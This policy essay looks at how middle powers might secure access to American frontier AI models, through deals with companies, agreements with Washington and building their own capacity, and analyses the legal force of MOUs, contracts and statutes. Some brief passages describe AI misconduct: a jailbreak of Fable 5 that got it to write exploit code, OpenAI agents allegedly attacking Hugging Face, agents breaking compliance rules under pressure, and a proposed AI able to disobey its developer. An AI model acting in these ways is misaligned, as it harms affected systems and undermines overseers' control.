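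Leicht's remedy is a compute-for-access deal between a country and an AI company. The country offers a site for data centres, quick permits and cheap or reserved electricity. The company pays for the data centres and signs a contract to supply frontier models "at least at parity with the US commercial market", which means it must sell in the host country whatever it sells to American businesses.

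The contract has a built-in penalty, because the host could cut the data centre's electricity and leave its chips idle if the company broke its promise. If Washington proposed a restriction, the company would ask for an exemption for the host country so that it could keep using the data centre, and Nvidia might support the request. Leicht thinks officials grant allies narrow exemptions quite readily, as long as someone involved in the discussions has a reason to ask for one.

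All this assumes that the host can build quickly. Leicht suggests a gigawatt of capacity within one to two years. Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy (2026), in *The Compute Coalition*, modelled the finances of a 100-megawatt data centre in ten countries and found that speed mattered more than any other factor they tested. A year's delay cost an American site about $550 million over its life, while doubling electricity prices cost $441 million. They estimate that a project takes 22 months in the United Arab Emirates, 24 in the United States, 34 in Britain, 40 in South Korea and 42 in Germany. They acknowledge that their assumptions are contestable, but on these figures several of the countries Leicht advises build too slowly to make the offer.

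Leicht asks only for commercial access. Governments that want the restricted models, or the versions that American agencies use, would also have to meet security standards, which would probably come from Washington and cover links to China. The interviewer, Tom Reed, objected that a company would be powerless if the US government decided to cut foreigners off, as it had the week before. Leicht called the June order a "red herring", because Anthropic had withdrawn Fable 5 from Americans too and so had not broken parity. This reply is weak, since the order was aimed at foreigners and Anthropic suspended everyone only because it could not check users' nationality in real time. Even with parity, a host country would still have lost the model.

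No country has signed such a deal. Leicht says that the Emirates lacked the leverage to ask for guarantees because they had struggled to get permission to import the chips at all, and that Norway negotiated before the need was obvious.

Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to very advanced AI, proposes the same exchange and adds two ways to tie companies to their foreign customers. Countries could use the models so widely that cutting them off would be expensive, and they could buy large stakes in the companies once these list on the stock market. Forethought also wants comparable access for allied armed forces, which goes further than Leicht's proposal. It doubts that relying on the companies will be enough. As a fallback, it suggests that countries threaten to sell chips and chipmaking equipment to China instead of the United States, which it concedes is far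 outside mainstream opinion.

A country without electricity to offer may have something else to bargain with. Chatham House's *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026) advises countries to dominate one part of the AI supply chain, as the Netherlands does with ASML's chipmaking machines. They could then negotiate "formalized partnerships" that offer this speciality in return for long-term access to models or computing capacity.

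In *The new AI taskforce should have one mission*, Coleman and Lawrence urge the British government's new AI taskforce to pursue compute-for-access deals. They repeat Leicht's argument that companies with capital in Britain would lobby Washington on its behalf. They also want enough computing capacity under British control to keep critical services running if the lobbying fails.

### Bargain with Washington

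Many people who would go to the US government first are Australian, and they usually start from the June order. Their case also has five premises.

1. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are subject to US law, and the US government can order them to stop serving foreigners.
2. A customer never takes possession of a model that runs on the company's computers. The company can change or withdraw it at any time, and Washington can tell the company to do so.
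3. A company cannot guarantee what its government may forbid, so only Washington can promise that access will continue.
4. Washington is going to decide which allies get which models, and allies that negotiate early can influence the rules.
5. Washington has reasons to agree, because American companies need foreign customers and sudden cut-offs push allies towards China or towards models of their own.

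Conclusion: a junior partner should seek an agreement with the US government that defines its access and limits the grounds for withdrawing it.

*America Is Creating Export-Grade Intelligence* (Chicago Policy Review, 2026) gives the most complete version of this view, comparing a frontier model with a fighter aircraft. The United States has sometimes kept its most advanced weapons for itself and sold allies a lesser version. An aircraft stays largely the same after delivery, but the provider of a hosted model, under pressure from Washington, can keep changing what the model does and who may use it. A country could therefore sign a satisfactory contract and find a year later that it was getting a slower or more limited model than American customers.

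The article predicts that the United States will give some countries better access to AI models than others. Japan, Britain, Australia and some European states would bargain for better models, shorter delays and protection against sudden withdrawal, and other partners would get less. If this is right, a junior partner that deals only with companies will have no part in negotiating the most important terms.

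The problem remained after the June order ended. Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026) reports that the Commerce Department kept the power to pull back access after it lifted the controls. Anthropic could sell the models abroad again, but it could not assure its foreign customers that they would keep access.

Leicht accepted much of this reasoning a year earlier. In the AI Frontiers article *In the Race for AI Supremacy, Can Countries Stay Neutral?* (2025), he wrote that middle powers' access depends on the foreign and trade policies of the great powers. If those powers restricted access to their best models, other countries would have to "pick a patron" and make themselves indispensable and trustworthy, like the NATO allies that receive nuclear technology under tight safeguards. He now favours bargaining with the companies because he thinks they can influence Washington more easily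 than a foreign government can.

An agreement with Washington would have to settle what determines the level of capability an ally receives, when the United States may restrict it, and how much protection the ally has against abrupt withdrawal. Chicago Policy Review proposes that the US government settle these questions in a general framework for allies. The framework would treat the use of a hosted model separately from the transfer of model weights, the files that let someone run the model independently. In return for the best access, allies would adopt common cybersecurity standards, report incidents, control who uses the models and limit onward transfer. Britain accepted similar limits on onward transfer in 1943 and 1958.

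Chatham House gives comparable advice to countries that choose to align with a superpower. It says they should obtain a bilateral agreement that specifies access guarantees, each side's obligations and the conditions for suspension. Its model is the United Arab Emirates, which used its capital and energy to gain advanced technology from the United States. It warns that an aligned country has few options if the superpower's priorities change.

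Australian writers have thought most about how to approach Washington. *After Mythos, Australia should prepare to battle for access to frontier AI*, published in The Strategist, the Australian Strategic Policy Institute's commentary site, recommends working through the US alliance to secure some form of privileged access. Another article in The Strategist suggests that Australia could make its case by offering to train models on its own territory, which would relieve America's strained power grid, and by pointing to its membership of the Five Eyes intelligence partnership and of AUKUS, its security pact with Britain and the United States. It cites the F-35 fighter, for which Australian firms make parts, as a precedent. Labor senator Raff Ciccone takes a similar line in *Australia must jump into the AI capability arms race*, presenting the country's new AI policies as a way to do its part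 alongside "our most trusted ally".

Australia already has some access to protect. The Strategist's *As Trump restricts frontier AI, Australia needs options* notes that Australian bodies, including the Australian Signals Directorate (the electronic intelligence agency), negotiated the use of Mythos to look for weaknesses in their systems.

The United States Studies Centre, at the University of Sydney, asks for the most. Its *Australia shouldn't try to build its own frontier AI. Here's why* makes influence over how the United States shares its models the immediate priority. Its *Sovereignty through managed dependence* asks for "unconditional capability parity" with what the United States has at home, and for American-supplied computing capacity inside Australia for sensitive work. It proposes negotiating with the US government, the AI companies and the data-centre providers together, so that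 a cut-off would damage all of them. This is close to Leicht's plan, but Australia would bargain with Washington instead of lobbying it.

Haydn Belfield suggests in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) that the United States and its allies could train frontier models together in a US-led public-private partnership, with a supply of advanced chips as an incentive to join. This proposal is the nearest modern equivalent of the Quebec Agreement, since allies would help make the technology as well as use it.

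These proposals are least developed on enforcement. Chicago Policy Review calls for "enforceable access rights" but does not say who would enforce them against the US government. It accepts that "negotiated dependence is still dependence", but argues that clear rules would at least make a sudden political decision less likely. It also advises Europe to rebuild its own capacity wherever it could not tolerate losing access.

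### Rely on neither

Two days after the June order, Canadian prime minister Mark Carney told reporters that it was "something that can happen with over-reliance on certain models". He blamed nobody, according to Bloomberg's *Carney Says Anthropic Ban Shows Risk of Relying on Big AI Models* (2026), but said countries would be at fault if they failed to "build out and diversify".

1. A company or the US government can end access for reasons that have nothing to do with the junior partner, and a promise from either leaves that power in place.
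2. The harm from a cut-off depends on how quickly the country can switch to something else.
3. A model slightly behind the best is good enough for most work, and several suppliers offer one.
4. A government can set rules for its own market and choose what the public sector buys without anyone's agreement.
5. Several countries acting together can buy and build on a scale that none of them could manage alone.

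A junior partner should regulate its home market, keep several suppliers and build shared capacity with other states, so that it can use American models without depending on them.

Singapore's senior minister of state Tan Kiat How made the first of these points before the order, when he told parliament on 5 May that the government had no direct access to Mythos and warned against assuming "early access to every frontier model". Singapore still signed its memorandum with Anthropic that October. A government can hold this view and still deal with the companies, provided its plans do not depend on what they offer.

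Siddharth Yadav, who recounts Tan's warning in an article for the think tank ORF Middle East, advises governments to worry less about which supplier to choose and more about how they would leave one. Chinese companies publish open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, and Yadav considers them sufficient for most business tasks. In April 2026 DeepSeek released one at about a seventh of the price of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7. US government evaluators judged the DeepSeek model to be roughly eight months behind the leading American models.

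A downloaded model is attractive here because nobody can switch it off from abroad. But its developer usually keeps the training data and methods secret, so a buyer cannot rule out hidden weaknesses. Yadav also expects American agencies to scrutinise countries that adopt Chinese models widely. He describes a choice between two kinds of dependence, so he strongly emphasises being able to change.

The main source on regulation and purchasing is *Middle power AI agency*, published by the American think tank Brookings in September 2026. It notes that access to the European market has changed how large American technology companies behave, but calls regulation without independent capability "dependence management". Public purchasing looks more promising. EU public authorities spend about €2 trillion a year on goods, services and works, or about 13.6% of the EU's GDP, while the EU and its members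 have offered up to €10 billion for new AI "gigafactories". Brookings wants governments to commit a fixed share of their purchases in areas such as telecommunications, defence and robotics, and to open those contracts to each other's suppliers. A company with guaranteed orders could borrow against them and invest early, as Airbus did.

A government can also attach conditions to the data centres that American companies want to build. The Strategist's *Not at the frontier, but at least Australian* (2026) recommends this, along with treating computing capacity as critical national infrastructure. Leicht would also bargain over the data centres, but would ask for a contract for access to American models.

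Brookings calls its plan "modular sovereignty". Countries would pool what requires scale, such as large training runs and computing capacity, and keep control of how they use the results. They would concentrate on AI for factories, hospitals, power grids and railways, where American companies are less entrenched and customers may care more about who controls a system than its price. They could start with Noetra, a Japanese project to build models for robots, which has 44 investors. Members would receive access in proportion to what they contributed, and no single country could block a decision.

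Others have proposed different partners and purposes. *Middle Powers Must Win the AI Deployment Race*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, suggests a partnership between Britain and Canada to speed up the use of AI in their economies and armed forces. Researchers writing for Uppsala University (2026) consider an AI developer owned by several democracies. No single European site has enough electricity to train a frontier model, but they argue that newer techniques let data centres in different countries share a training run.

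Political opinion has moved this way since June. Chatham House's *What the UK government should do on AI and tech policy* (2026) says that a British strategy based only on closeness to the United States "looks less sensible with every passing day". CEPA's *US AI export controls cause furor* reports that Aura Salla, a member of the European Parliament who once worked for Meta, said in a debate there that Europe could not keep building on access that a foreign government could switch off overnight. Salla wants Europe to reserve part of its market for European technology and to build its own frontier AI.

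Building a competitive frontier model is the most expensive of these ambitions. Leicht estimates that a coalition of allied democracies would need about $500 billion over four years and some three million of Nvidia's advanced chips, and he expects the cost to rise by at least $100 billion if they wait six months. He thinks it probably won't happen. But he concedes that building one is the only way to be certain of access if the best models matter as much as he fears and Washington is as unreliable as some believe.

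The Brookings plan is less ambitious, but it would still cost several hundred billion dollars and leave the American veto over hardware in place. Noetra alone intends to use about 27,500 Nvidia processors. Washington might also object to the plan. Reuters obtained a draft State Department letter telling countries that they could not belong to both Pax Silica, a US-led group on AI supply chains, and "duplicative initiatives" whose expectations conflict with Pax Silica's. It is unclear whether the department sent the letter.

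Supporters of independence can answer that a country does not need it everywhere. The Strategist's *To maintain access to frontier AI, decide where independence matters most* doubts that Australia's minerals and data-centre sites would ever compel the owners of frontier models to reciprocate. It asks whether a government should let a foreign government negotiate over its critical capabilities. On this reasoning, a country should first identify the services it cannot do without and secure those by its own means. It could then buy American models for the rest and accept the risk of an interruption.

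### The questions of fact between them

Part of this disagreement is about how much risk a country should tolerate, which evidence will not resolve. The rest is about four questions of fact.

1. Does anything bind a company to its promise? Leicht relies on a contract backed by the threat of an unpowered data centre. The agreements that governments have signed so far are mostly statements of intent, and those who favour regulation expect a law to hold a company better than either.

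2. Can Washington set the promise aside? Everyone accepts that it has some power to do so. They differ over how far that power reaches and whether a company with investments abroad could persuade officials not to use it.

3. What can a junior partner offer or withhold? Leicht thinks electricity and sites are valuable enough to buy a guarantee. The Australian proposals add military and intelligence cooperation, and Brookings adds joint purchasing. If none of these is worth much to the other side, a junior partner will get little from any negotiation and has more reason to invest in alternatives.

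4. Would a promise from Washington hold better than one from a company? The US government can bind the companies, but it may be no more willing to bind itself, and a later president or Congress could change the terms.

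## Whether anything binds the company

An AI company that breaks a promise to a foreign government may face embarrassment, a claim for damages or a regulator's fine, depending on whether the promise is backed by a memorandum of understanding (MOU), a contract or a statute. Governments have mostly settled for MOUs, the weakest of the three. Contracts and statutes are stronger, but the companies' standard contracts let them stop supply at little cost, and the statutes passed so far regulate how companies test their models without requiring them to sell any.

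### Memoranda of understanding

If business partners declare that their agreement has no legal force, English courts will not enforce it. In 1913 JR Crompton, a British paper maker, and Rose and Frank, its sole US distributor, signed a document pledging their honour to carry out their arrangement but excluding the jurisdiction of the courts. Crompton later refused some of the distributor's orders, and Rose and Frank sued. In *Rose and Frank Co v JR Crompton and Bros Ltd*, decided in December 1924, the House of Lords gave effect to the exclusion. A party that breaks such an agreement damages its reputation, but the other party recovers nothing in court.

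Crompton was still liable on the orders it had already accepted, because the Lords treated each one as an ordinary contract of sale. The same distinction would probably apply to Britain's memoranda. DSIT could not sue Google for denying AISI the "priority" it promised, but a department that bought access to Gemini under a separate contract could enforce that contract.

A long record of cooperation would not help much either. Baird Textile had supplied clothes to Marks & Spencer for thirty years when the retailer ended the arrangement without warning. In 2001 the Court of Appeal refused to infer a contract requiring reasonable notice. On this reasoning, AISI's past access to models gives it no right to examine new ones.

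Outside the courts, a minister can publicise a broken promise, and AISI can tell other governments that a company has stopped cooperating. Both depend on people seeing that the company broke its word, which is difficult when the parties never defined "priority". A minister could also favour a rival in the next round of purchasing, but the Google DeepMind MOU makes that awkward for Britain because it rules out any effect on procurement.

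### How well companies keep voluntary promises

The best evidence on whether reputation is enough to bind a company comes from the United States. In July 2023 the White House obtained eight voluntary commitments from seven AI companies, and nine more companies signed over the following year. The commitments included having outsiders test the models, sharing information about risks, protecting model weights and reporting publicly on what the models can do.

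In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) broke the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and scored all 16 companies on what each had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers scored every item independently. They agreed on about three-quarters of the items, and the whole team settled the rest.

The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80% and Google with 77%. Apple, the last to sign, scored 13%. The three companies that matter most to a junior partner look fairly reliable on these figures.

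Companies look less reliable on the promises a junior partner would care about most. Only OpenAI and Anthropic earned the point for sharing information with government, through agreements that let the US AI Safety Institute examine their models directly. Google did not earn it. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, where eleven of the sixteen scored zero. The average for that commitment is 17% in the paper's abstract and 22.9% in its results, but either way it is the lowest of the eight commitments.

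The study measures what companies disclosed, which is only a rough guide to what they did. A company that kept a promise without disclosing it would score zero, although most of the commitments did not require it to publish anything. But some of the scoring was generous. Meta got the point for protecting children because it works with child-safety organisations, even though encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some abuse. The study also cannot separate the effect of the pledges from what companies would have done anyway. For example, all sixteen published information about their models' capabilities, but this information also helps to sell the models.

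Wang and colleagues mostly blame the way the White House designed the commitments, with vague wording and nobody assigned to check compliance. They recommend that future commitments specify a goal and the evidence that would show a company had met it, and suggest companies publish a progress report after six months. Britain's MOUs have the same faults. DSIT could correct them without making the documents legally binding, for instance by agreeing how many days AISI gets with a model before release and publishing whether AISI got that time.

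### Contracts for access

A state contract, one between a government and a private company, gives the government a claim it can enforce, but how much that claim is worth depends on a few clauses. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* and OpenAI's services agreement (May 2025 version) are the companies' standard terms for organisations, so they indicate where a government's negotiation would start.

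| Clause | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| When the company may end the contract | At any time on 30 days' notice; immediately if it reasonably believes the law prohibits supply | If the customer commits a serious breach and does not correct it within 30 days, or becomes insolvent |
| When the company may suspend access | If the law prohibits supply, supply becomes materially more expensive, a vendor withdraws, or there is a security risk or misuse | If the law requires it, the customer breaks the rules, or there is a security emergency |
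| Limit on damages | Fees paid in the previous 12 months; nothing for a suspension | Payments in the previous 12 months, except for gross negligence or wilful misconduct |
| Disputes | Arbitration in Dublin for customers in the UK, Switzerland and the European Economic Area, and in San Francisco for all others | Final and binding arbitration |

OpenAI's terms are safer than Anthropic's for a customer that has done nothing wrong. OpenAI has no general right to end the contract before the purchased term is over, whereas Anthropic can end any customer's contract on a month's notice. If OpenAI cut off a government deliberately and without a legal reason, the government could also argue that this was wilful misconduct and that the limit on damages therefore didn't apply.

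Neither contract would help much if Washington prohibited supply, since both companies could suspend access immediately. *Who pulls the plug* (2026), published by the London law firm Mishcon de Reya two days after the June order, warned that most agreements with AI providers allow them to suspend access to comply with regulations. It advised organisations to find out what remedies, if any, they have.

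Anthropic's right to suspend is broader, covering cases in which supply "would result in a material increase in the cost of providing the Services". If computing capacity becomes as scarce as Leicht expects, Anthropic might be able to suspend a foreign customer simply because serving it had become too expensive.

The other serious weakness is that damages are normally limited to what the customer paid over the past year. Suppose a health ministry paid £2 million for a model in that time, and moving its systems to another supplier would cost £20 million. If the company broke the contract by stopping supply, the ministry could normally recover no more than £2 million. Anthropic's terms expressly exclude the cost of substitute services. A testing institute that paid nothing for its access could recover nothing under the same limit.

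The government may want the service rather than money. Anthropic's terms allow for "equitable relief", which includes an order to perform the contract. But common-law courts usually prefer to award damages and seldom order a business to keep running a complicated service. They would be even less likely to do so if American law prohibited the company from providing the service.

The companies can also change what they supply. Anthropic may revise its terms on 30 days' notice, or immediately in response to a new law, and the terms do not guarantee any particular model. An OpenAI customer whose service gets materially worse may leave but has no right to the old service. OpenAI's *Service terms*, updated in November 2026, also override the customer's own agreement if the two conflict. A government would need to have that rule removed before it could rely on any special conditions it had negotiated.

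A government with enough bargaining power would ask for a different contract, with a fixed term of several years and a definition of parity, such as access on the same day as American businesses. It could agree in advance on compensation for a cut-off, at a level that reflects the cost of switching. It would also want a change-of-law clause, which decides who bears the loss when a new law prevents performance. Under the standard terms, the customer bears nearly all of that loss. A better clause would make the company refund advance payments and help pay for the move to another supplier, even when the cut-off was not its fault.

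### Why a company deal is not a treaty

A government may not be able to avoid these weaknesses by treating its deal as an international agreement, because the International Court of Justice rejected a similar argument in the *Anglo-Iranian Oil Co.* case of 1952. Iran had nationalised its oil industry in 1951, including a British company's operations, and Britain took Iran to the court. The court's jurisdiction depended on whether the dispute concerned a treaty. Britain argued that the company's 1933 concession was a treaty as well as a contract, because the League of Nations had helped to bring it about.

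The court disagreed by nine votes to five. The British government had not signed the concession, so Iran owed Britain nothing under it. By the same reasoning, an agreement between Britain and Anthropic creates no obligations for the United States. Britain could not take Anthropic to the court either, since only states can appear before it.

Some arbitrators have since given state contracts a limited international standing. In 1973 and 1974 Libya nationalised oil concessions held by Texaco and another American company. Under the concessions, Libyan law applied only where it agreed with international law, and a stabilisation clause barred Libya from altering the companies' rights without their consent. In *Texaco v Libya* (1977) the sole arbitrator, René-Jean Dupuy, held that these terms had placed the contracts under international law and that Libya had to restore the concessions. Libya refused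 to take part in the case but later settled by supplying about $152 million of crude oil.

Not all arbitrators have shared Dupuy's view. When BP and LIAMCO, another oil company, brought cases over very similar Libyan concessions, the arbitrators awarded only damages. Dupuy's doctrine would also protect a junior partner less than it protected Texaco, whose dispute was with the state that had signed its contract. A junior partner mainly fears an order from the United States, which would not have signed anything, so no stabilisation clause could restrain it.

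Ordinary commercial arbitration is more useful. The United States and more than 160 other countries have joined the New York Convention of 1958, which requires their courts to enforce foreign arbitral awards with few exceptions. A government that won damages in an arbitration in Dublin could therefore try to collect them from a company's assets in California.

Investment arbitration mostly serves investors. In an investment treaty, two states promise to treat each other's investors fairly and let an investor bring a claim against the state that hosts its business. The investor makes no promises in return, so the host state usually has no basis for a claim of its own. Some tribunals have accepted counterclaims. Ecuador won about $42 million from the American oil company Burlington in 2017 for environmental damage and neglected infrastructure, but only after Burlington had started the case,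 and Burlington won far more.

Investor claims could weaken the threat behind Leicht's compute-for-access deal. If the host country cut a data centre's electricity, the company might claim the value of its idle investment. American trade agreements with South Korea and Singapore allow investors to bring such claims, but the one with Australia does not, and Britain has no investment treaty with the United States. In any case, the contract should give the host country the right to cut the power, so that doing so is not itself a breach.

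### Legislation

A government can avoid the problem of consent by passing a law. The EU's AI Act of 2024 has the most developed rules for companies that build general-purpose models. If a model carries "systemic risk", its developer must test it, including by trying to make it misbehave. The developer must also assess and reduce the model's risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft.

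Under the Act's timetable, the European Commission could enforce these duties from 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate models itself and order a company to withdraw a model from the European market. It can also fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. No government has comparable powers under an MOU.

However, the detailed instructions for meeting these duties are in a code of practice that binds only the companies that sign it. According to *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026), a company can rely on the code as evidence of compliance, but following it does not create a legal presumption that the company has complied. Only official technical standards can create that presumption, and none exist yet for these models. The EU has also abolished the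 Commission's power to extend the code to every company.

For a country that wants access, the bigger limitation is that the Act regulates models placed on the European market but does not oblige a company to place them there. A developer can avoid many of the duties by withholding a model from Europe. Even after Anthropic signed the code, the EU's AI Office struggled to get access to Mythos. A law like this can make a company that wants to sell in a large market provide information and testing, but it is a poor way to obtain a model the company would rather withhold.

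The EU also might not use its powers. Leicht, whose argument Schwab and colleagues set out to test, thinks enforcement against frontier developers is politically fragile and notes repeated delays in putting the Act into effect.

Countries outside the EU may still benefit from its rules, though Schwab and colleagues describe a disagreement about how much. Some researchers expect companies to sell the same model everywhere but provide the full documentation only in Europe, because keeping two sets of paperwork is cheap. Others reply that the code's safety measures apply to the model itself, so adopting them worldwide is cheaper than building a separate European version. Both can be partly right. A user in Sydney would benefit from better safeguards, but the incident reports would still go to the European authorities, and Australia would have to ask to see them.

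Few other countries have tried to bind developers. Schwab and colleagues examined the rules in twenty jurisdictions that host no frontier developer, as they stood on 30 July 2026, and found that only 22% of the relevant provisions were in binding law. Of 136 provisions on evaluating models, six were binding. Two of the six applied to the company that builds the model, one in the EU and one in South Korea, although the paper's abstract names only the EU. Kenya, Nigeria, Brazil and Chile have drafted strict duties for developers but not enacted them.

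South Korea's law is the closest example from a single mid-sized country. It imposes risk-management duties on AI businesses, including developers, but does not mention the catastrophic risks that the European code covers, such as help with biological weapons. Its maximum fine is 30 million won, around $20,000, which would be negligible for a frontier company.

Britain accounts for a third of the provisions in the study that make a public authority responsible for assessing AI risks, but it places no binding duty on developers to cooperate. Almost every evaluation body in the study lacks the power to act on its findings. Parliament could require companies to give AISI their models some weeks before releasing them in Britain, which would be worth more than "priority technical access". Companies might then release their models in Britain later than elsewhere.

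### What California and Delaware obtained from OpenAI

The attorneys general of California and Delaware got firmer promises from OpenAI than any in the MOUs with foreign governments. OpenAI began as a nonprofit, and in 2024 it planned to convert into a for-profit company. California's attorney general supervises charitable assets in the state, where OpenAI has its headquarters. In Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated, the attorney general represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries, in this case "all of humanity". OpenAI would have found it hard to restructure while either of them objected.

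Delaware Attorney General Kathy Jennings began a review in October 2024 and hired independent lawyers and a financial adviser. The California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025) describes an investigation of a year and a half and "extensive negotiations". In October 2025 both attorneys general agreed not to object to OpenAI's revised plan.

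The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) lists the conditions. The nonprofit keeps control of the new for-profit company and appoints its directors. On questions of safety and security, the directors may consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' financial interests. A safety committee of the nonprofit can stop the release of a model, even one that meets the company's own risk thresholds.

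The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) shares its title with Britain's agreements but is much closer to a contract. The signatories affirmed that they had authority to bind their parties. Disputes go to the Superior Court in San Francisco, and the agreement ends only if both sides consent in writing. OpenAI must give at least 21 days' notice before it approves a change of control, alters its mission or moves its headquarters out of California. The Attorney General may hire experts to examine any of these changes at OpenAI's expense. OpenAI's senior staff must also be available to meet his office every quarter.

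These terms have gaps. The right to notice gives Bonta time to react but no veto. OpenAI's promise to stay in California is subject to its directors' duties under Delaware law. CalMatters' *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025) reported that critics considered the deal "full of holes". According to the Economic Security Project, a coalition asked Bonta in 2026 to revisit the deal before OpenAI's planned stock market listing. It wanted an independent valuation of the nonprofit's assets and a check on whether the nonprofit's oversight was independent.

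The agreement was soon tested. In July 2026 OpenAI's experimental agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, and Bonta sued in November. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, which cites the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards and answered subpoenas with little more than published material and redacted messages. If this is true, even an official with a signed agreement, regular meetings and subpoena power struggled to learn what had happened inside the company.

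The lawsuit also suggests that promises can be useful even when they are not contracts. A company that advertises safeguards it does not have may break the law on misleading statements, and many junior partners have similar consumer laws. Since January 2026, California has gone further and required large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, reported an early accusation that OpenAI had not complied. A junior partner could pass a similar law for any company that sells in its market, and could then hold the company to its own published policy.

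Jennings and Bonta got binding terms because OpenAI wanted their approval and they negotiated before giving it. A foreign government is in that position less often, but it can be, for example when a company asks it to approve a merger or a data centre.

### New owners, shareholders and chief executives

A contract binds a company whoever runs it, but an MOU depends more on the people who signed it. A new chief executive could drop OpenAI's or Anthropic's promises to Britain without breaking any rule. The companies' White House commitments formally remained in place after President Biden's executive order on AI was rescinded, but nobody was responsible for monitoring them.

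Anthropic's standard terms let it transfer its contracts to a buyer of substantially all its business without asking its customers. The buyer would take on Anthropic's obligations under those contracts, along with its right to end them on 30 days' notice. A government might then depend on an owner it would never have chosen. The government could ask for the same 21 days' warning that California obtained, and for a right to end the deal and recover any advance payments.

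After a stock market listing, new shareholders may resent an expensive promise, such as computing capacity reserved for a foreign ministry. OpenAI was already cutting its spending ahead of a listing when it paused Stargate UK. But a listed company must tell investors about its most important contracts and risks, and they can sue if it misleads them, so it would be harder to quietly abandon an access guarantee large enough to matter to them.

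Forethought wants countries to buy stakes in AI companies in return for guaranteed access. At OpenAI, a stake would bring little influence by itself, because the nonprofit has the sole power to appoint directors and must approve any new shares that carry a vote on them. The guarantee of access would have to be in a separate contract. Even then, the safety committee could stop a model's release, and the investor's financial interests would not be a permitted reason to overrule it.

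### Commitments built into a model

All these promises depend on people keeping them. Forethought has therefore considered building the commitment into the AI itself by training a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human, to ensure that allied countries keep equal access to frontier models. The idea extends a proposal that the United States build AI that would refuse to help it attack other countries or interfere with their sovereignty. American leaders could then make a promise that their successors could not break.

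Forethought acknowledges that the United States could retrain the AI, switch it off, build a stronger one or destroy its data centres. To rule this out, the United States would have to give up military and political power to AI permanently, which Forethought admits might "seem insane" to Americans. Its allies could not verify the promise just by inspecting how developers trained the AI. They would need to know that no group of people and other AIs could overpower the AI, which Forethought compares to predicting the winner of a civil war.

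A simpler problem is that the company controls who can log in to the model, through its accounts and data centres. A model trained to treat British and American users equally cannot help a British user whose account the company has closed. The commitment to equal treatment would protect access only if the AI also ran the accounts and data centres and could disobey the company.

Matthijs Maas and Tobi Olasunkanmi have proposed a less drastic option, which they call treaty-following AI. Such an agent would reason through the legal issues step by step and refuse any action that violated a particular treaty, but otherwise obey its users. *Mind The Gap* (2026) objects that a language model predicts text and does not weigh legal risk as a judge would. This objection is not decisive, because an ally needs the agent to refuse reliably and has little reason to care how it decides. A bigger obstacle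 is that a company's access deal is not a treaty, so the junior partner would first have to negotiate one with Washington.

Current models are not reliable enough for this. In *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?*, Okamoto, Erol and Erol (2026) tested twelve language models as purchasing assistants that had to comply with regulations. Financial incentives, demands from managers and pressure from employees each caused large failures. Including the rule in a model's instructions did not ensure compliance. Specifying a penalty could make matters worse, because the model might weigh the penalty against the benefits of breaking the rule. Benchmark scores did not predict which models would behave well.

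*Proof-Carrying Contracts* (2026) proposes turning an agreement into precise rules and using automated proof tools to check an agent's actions against them, so that enforcement does not depend on the agent's willingness to comply. This might suit a narrow promise, such as that requests from an allied country will wait no longer than American ones. But the check would run on the company's own computers, and the company could remove it.

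In the meantime, Forethought wants allies to demand transparency about the model specifications (written rules of behaviour) of powerful AI that the US government uses. An ally that could read those rules would notice if someone removed a commitment to it. The people who wrote the rules could still rewrite them, so the ally would also need a way to respond.

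## Whether Washington can set a company's promise aside

The US government can stop an American AI company from keeping a promise to an ally, and in 2026 it did so twice. In June the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off every foreign user of its two newest models. In September the White House asked Anthropic and OpenAI to withhold new models from Britain's AISI until American agencies had tested them, and Anthropic, at least, appears to have complied. Neither restriction lasted long, which gives some hope to allies that still want to bargain with the companies.

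### The order of 12 June

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the same underlying model with different safeguards, on 9 June 2026. Fable 5, the more restricted version, was on general sale. Mythos 5 would do more with software vulnerabilities, so Anthropic supplied it only to partners in Project Glasswing, its programme for organisations that defend computer systems.

Three days later, at 5.21pm Washington time, Anthropic received an export control directive, a government order that forbids supplying named technology to foreigners. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the directive covered every foreign national, including those living in the United States and Anthropic's foreign staff. Anthropic could not check nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone, but its older models stayed available.

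The order came after researchers at Amazon, an investor in Anthropic, found a way to prompt Fable 5 that got around its safeguards. The model then identified several software vulnerabilities and wrote code showing how an attacker could exploit one of them. Bracy's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic* recounts press reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, took the finding to the government and that Amodei then argued with senior officials in a series of tense calls. One White House official called the export controls "a last resort after begging them for hours to work with us".

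Anthropic considered the finding too minor to justify recalling a product. According to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), every model the company tested could produce the same exploit code, including its own small Haiku 4.5 and Kimi K2.7, a freely available Chinese model. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, but nearly 80 cybersecurity executives and experts made a similar point in an open letter, describing Anthropic's models as good at finding flaws but "not uniquely good". If they were right, an ally could not have predicted the order by studying how dangerous Fable 5 was. British users lost access to the model even though AISI was one of the bodies that had tried to break its safeguards before launch.

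The Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, cited national security in his letter to Amodei but gave no details. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls the order the first known use of American export controls against a particular frontier model. The order applied to foreigners inside the United States because American law can treat giving them controlled technology as a "deemed export" to their own countries.

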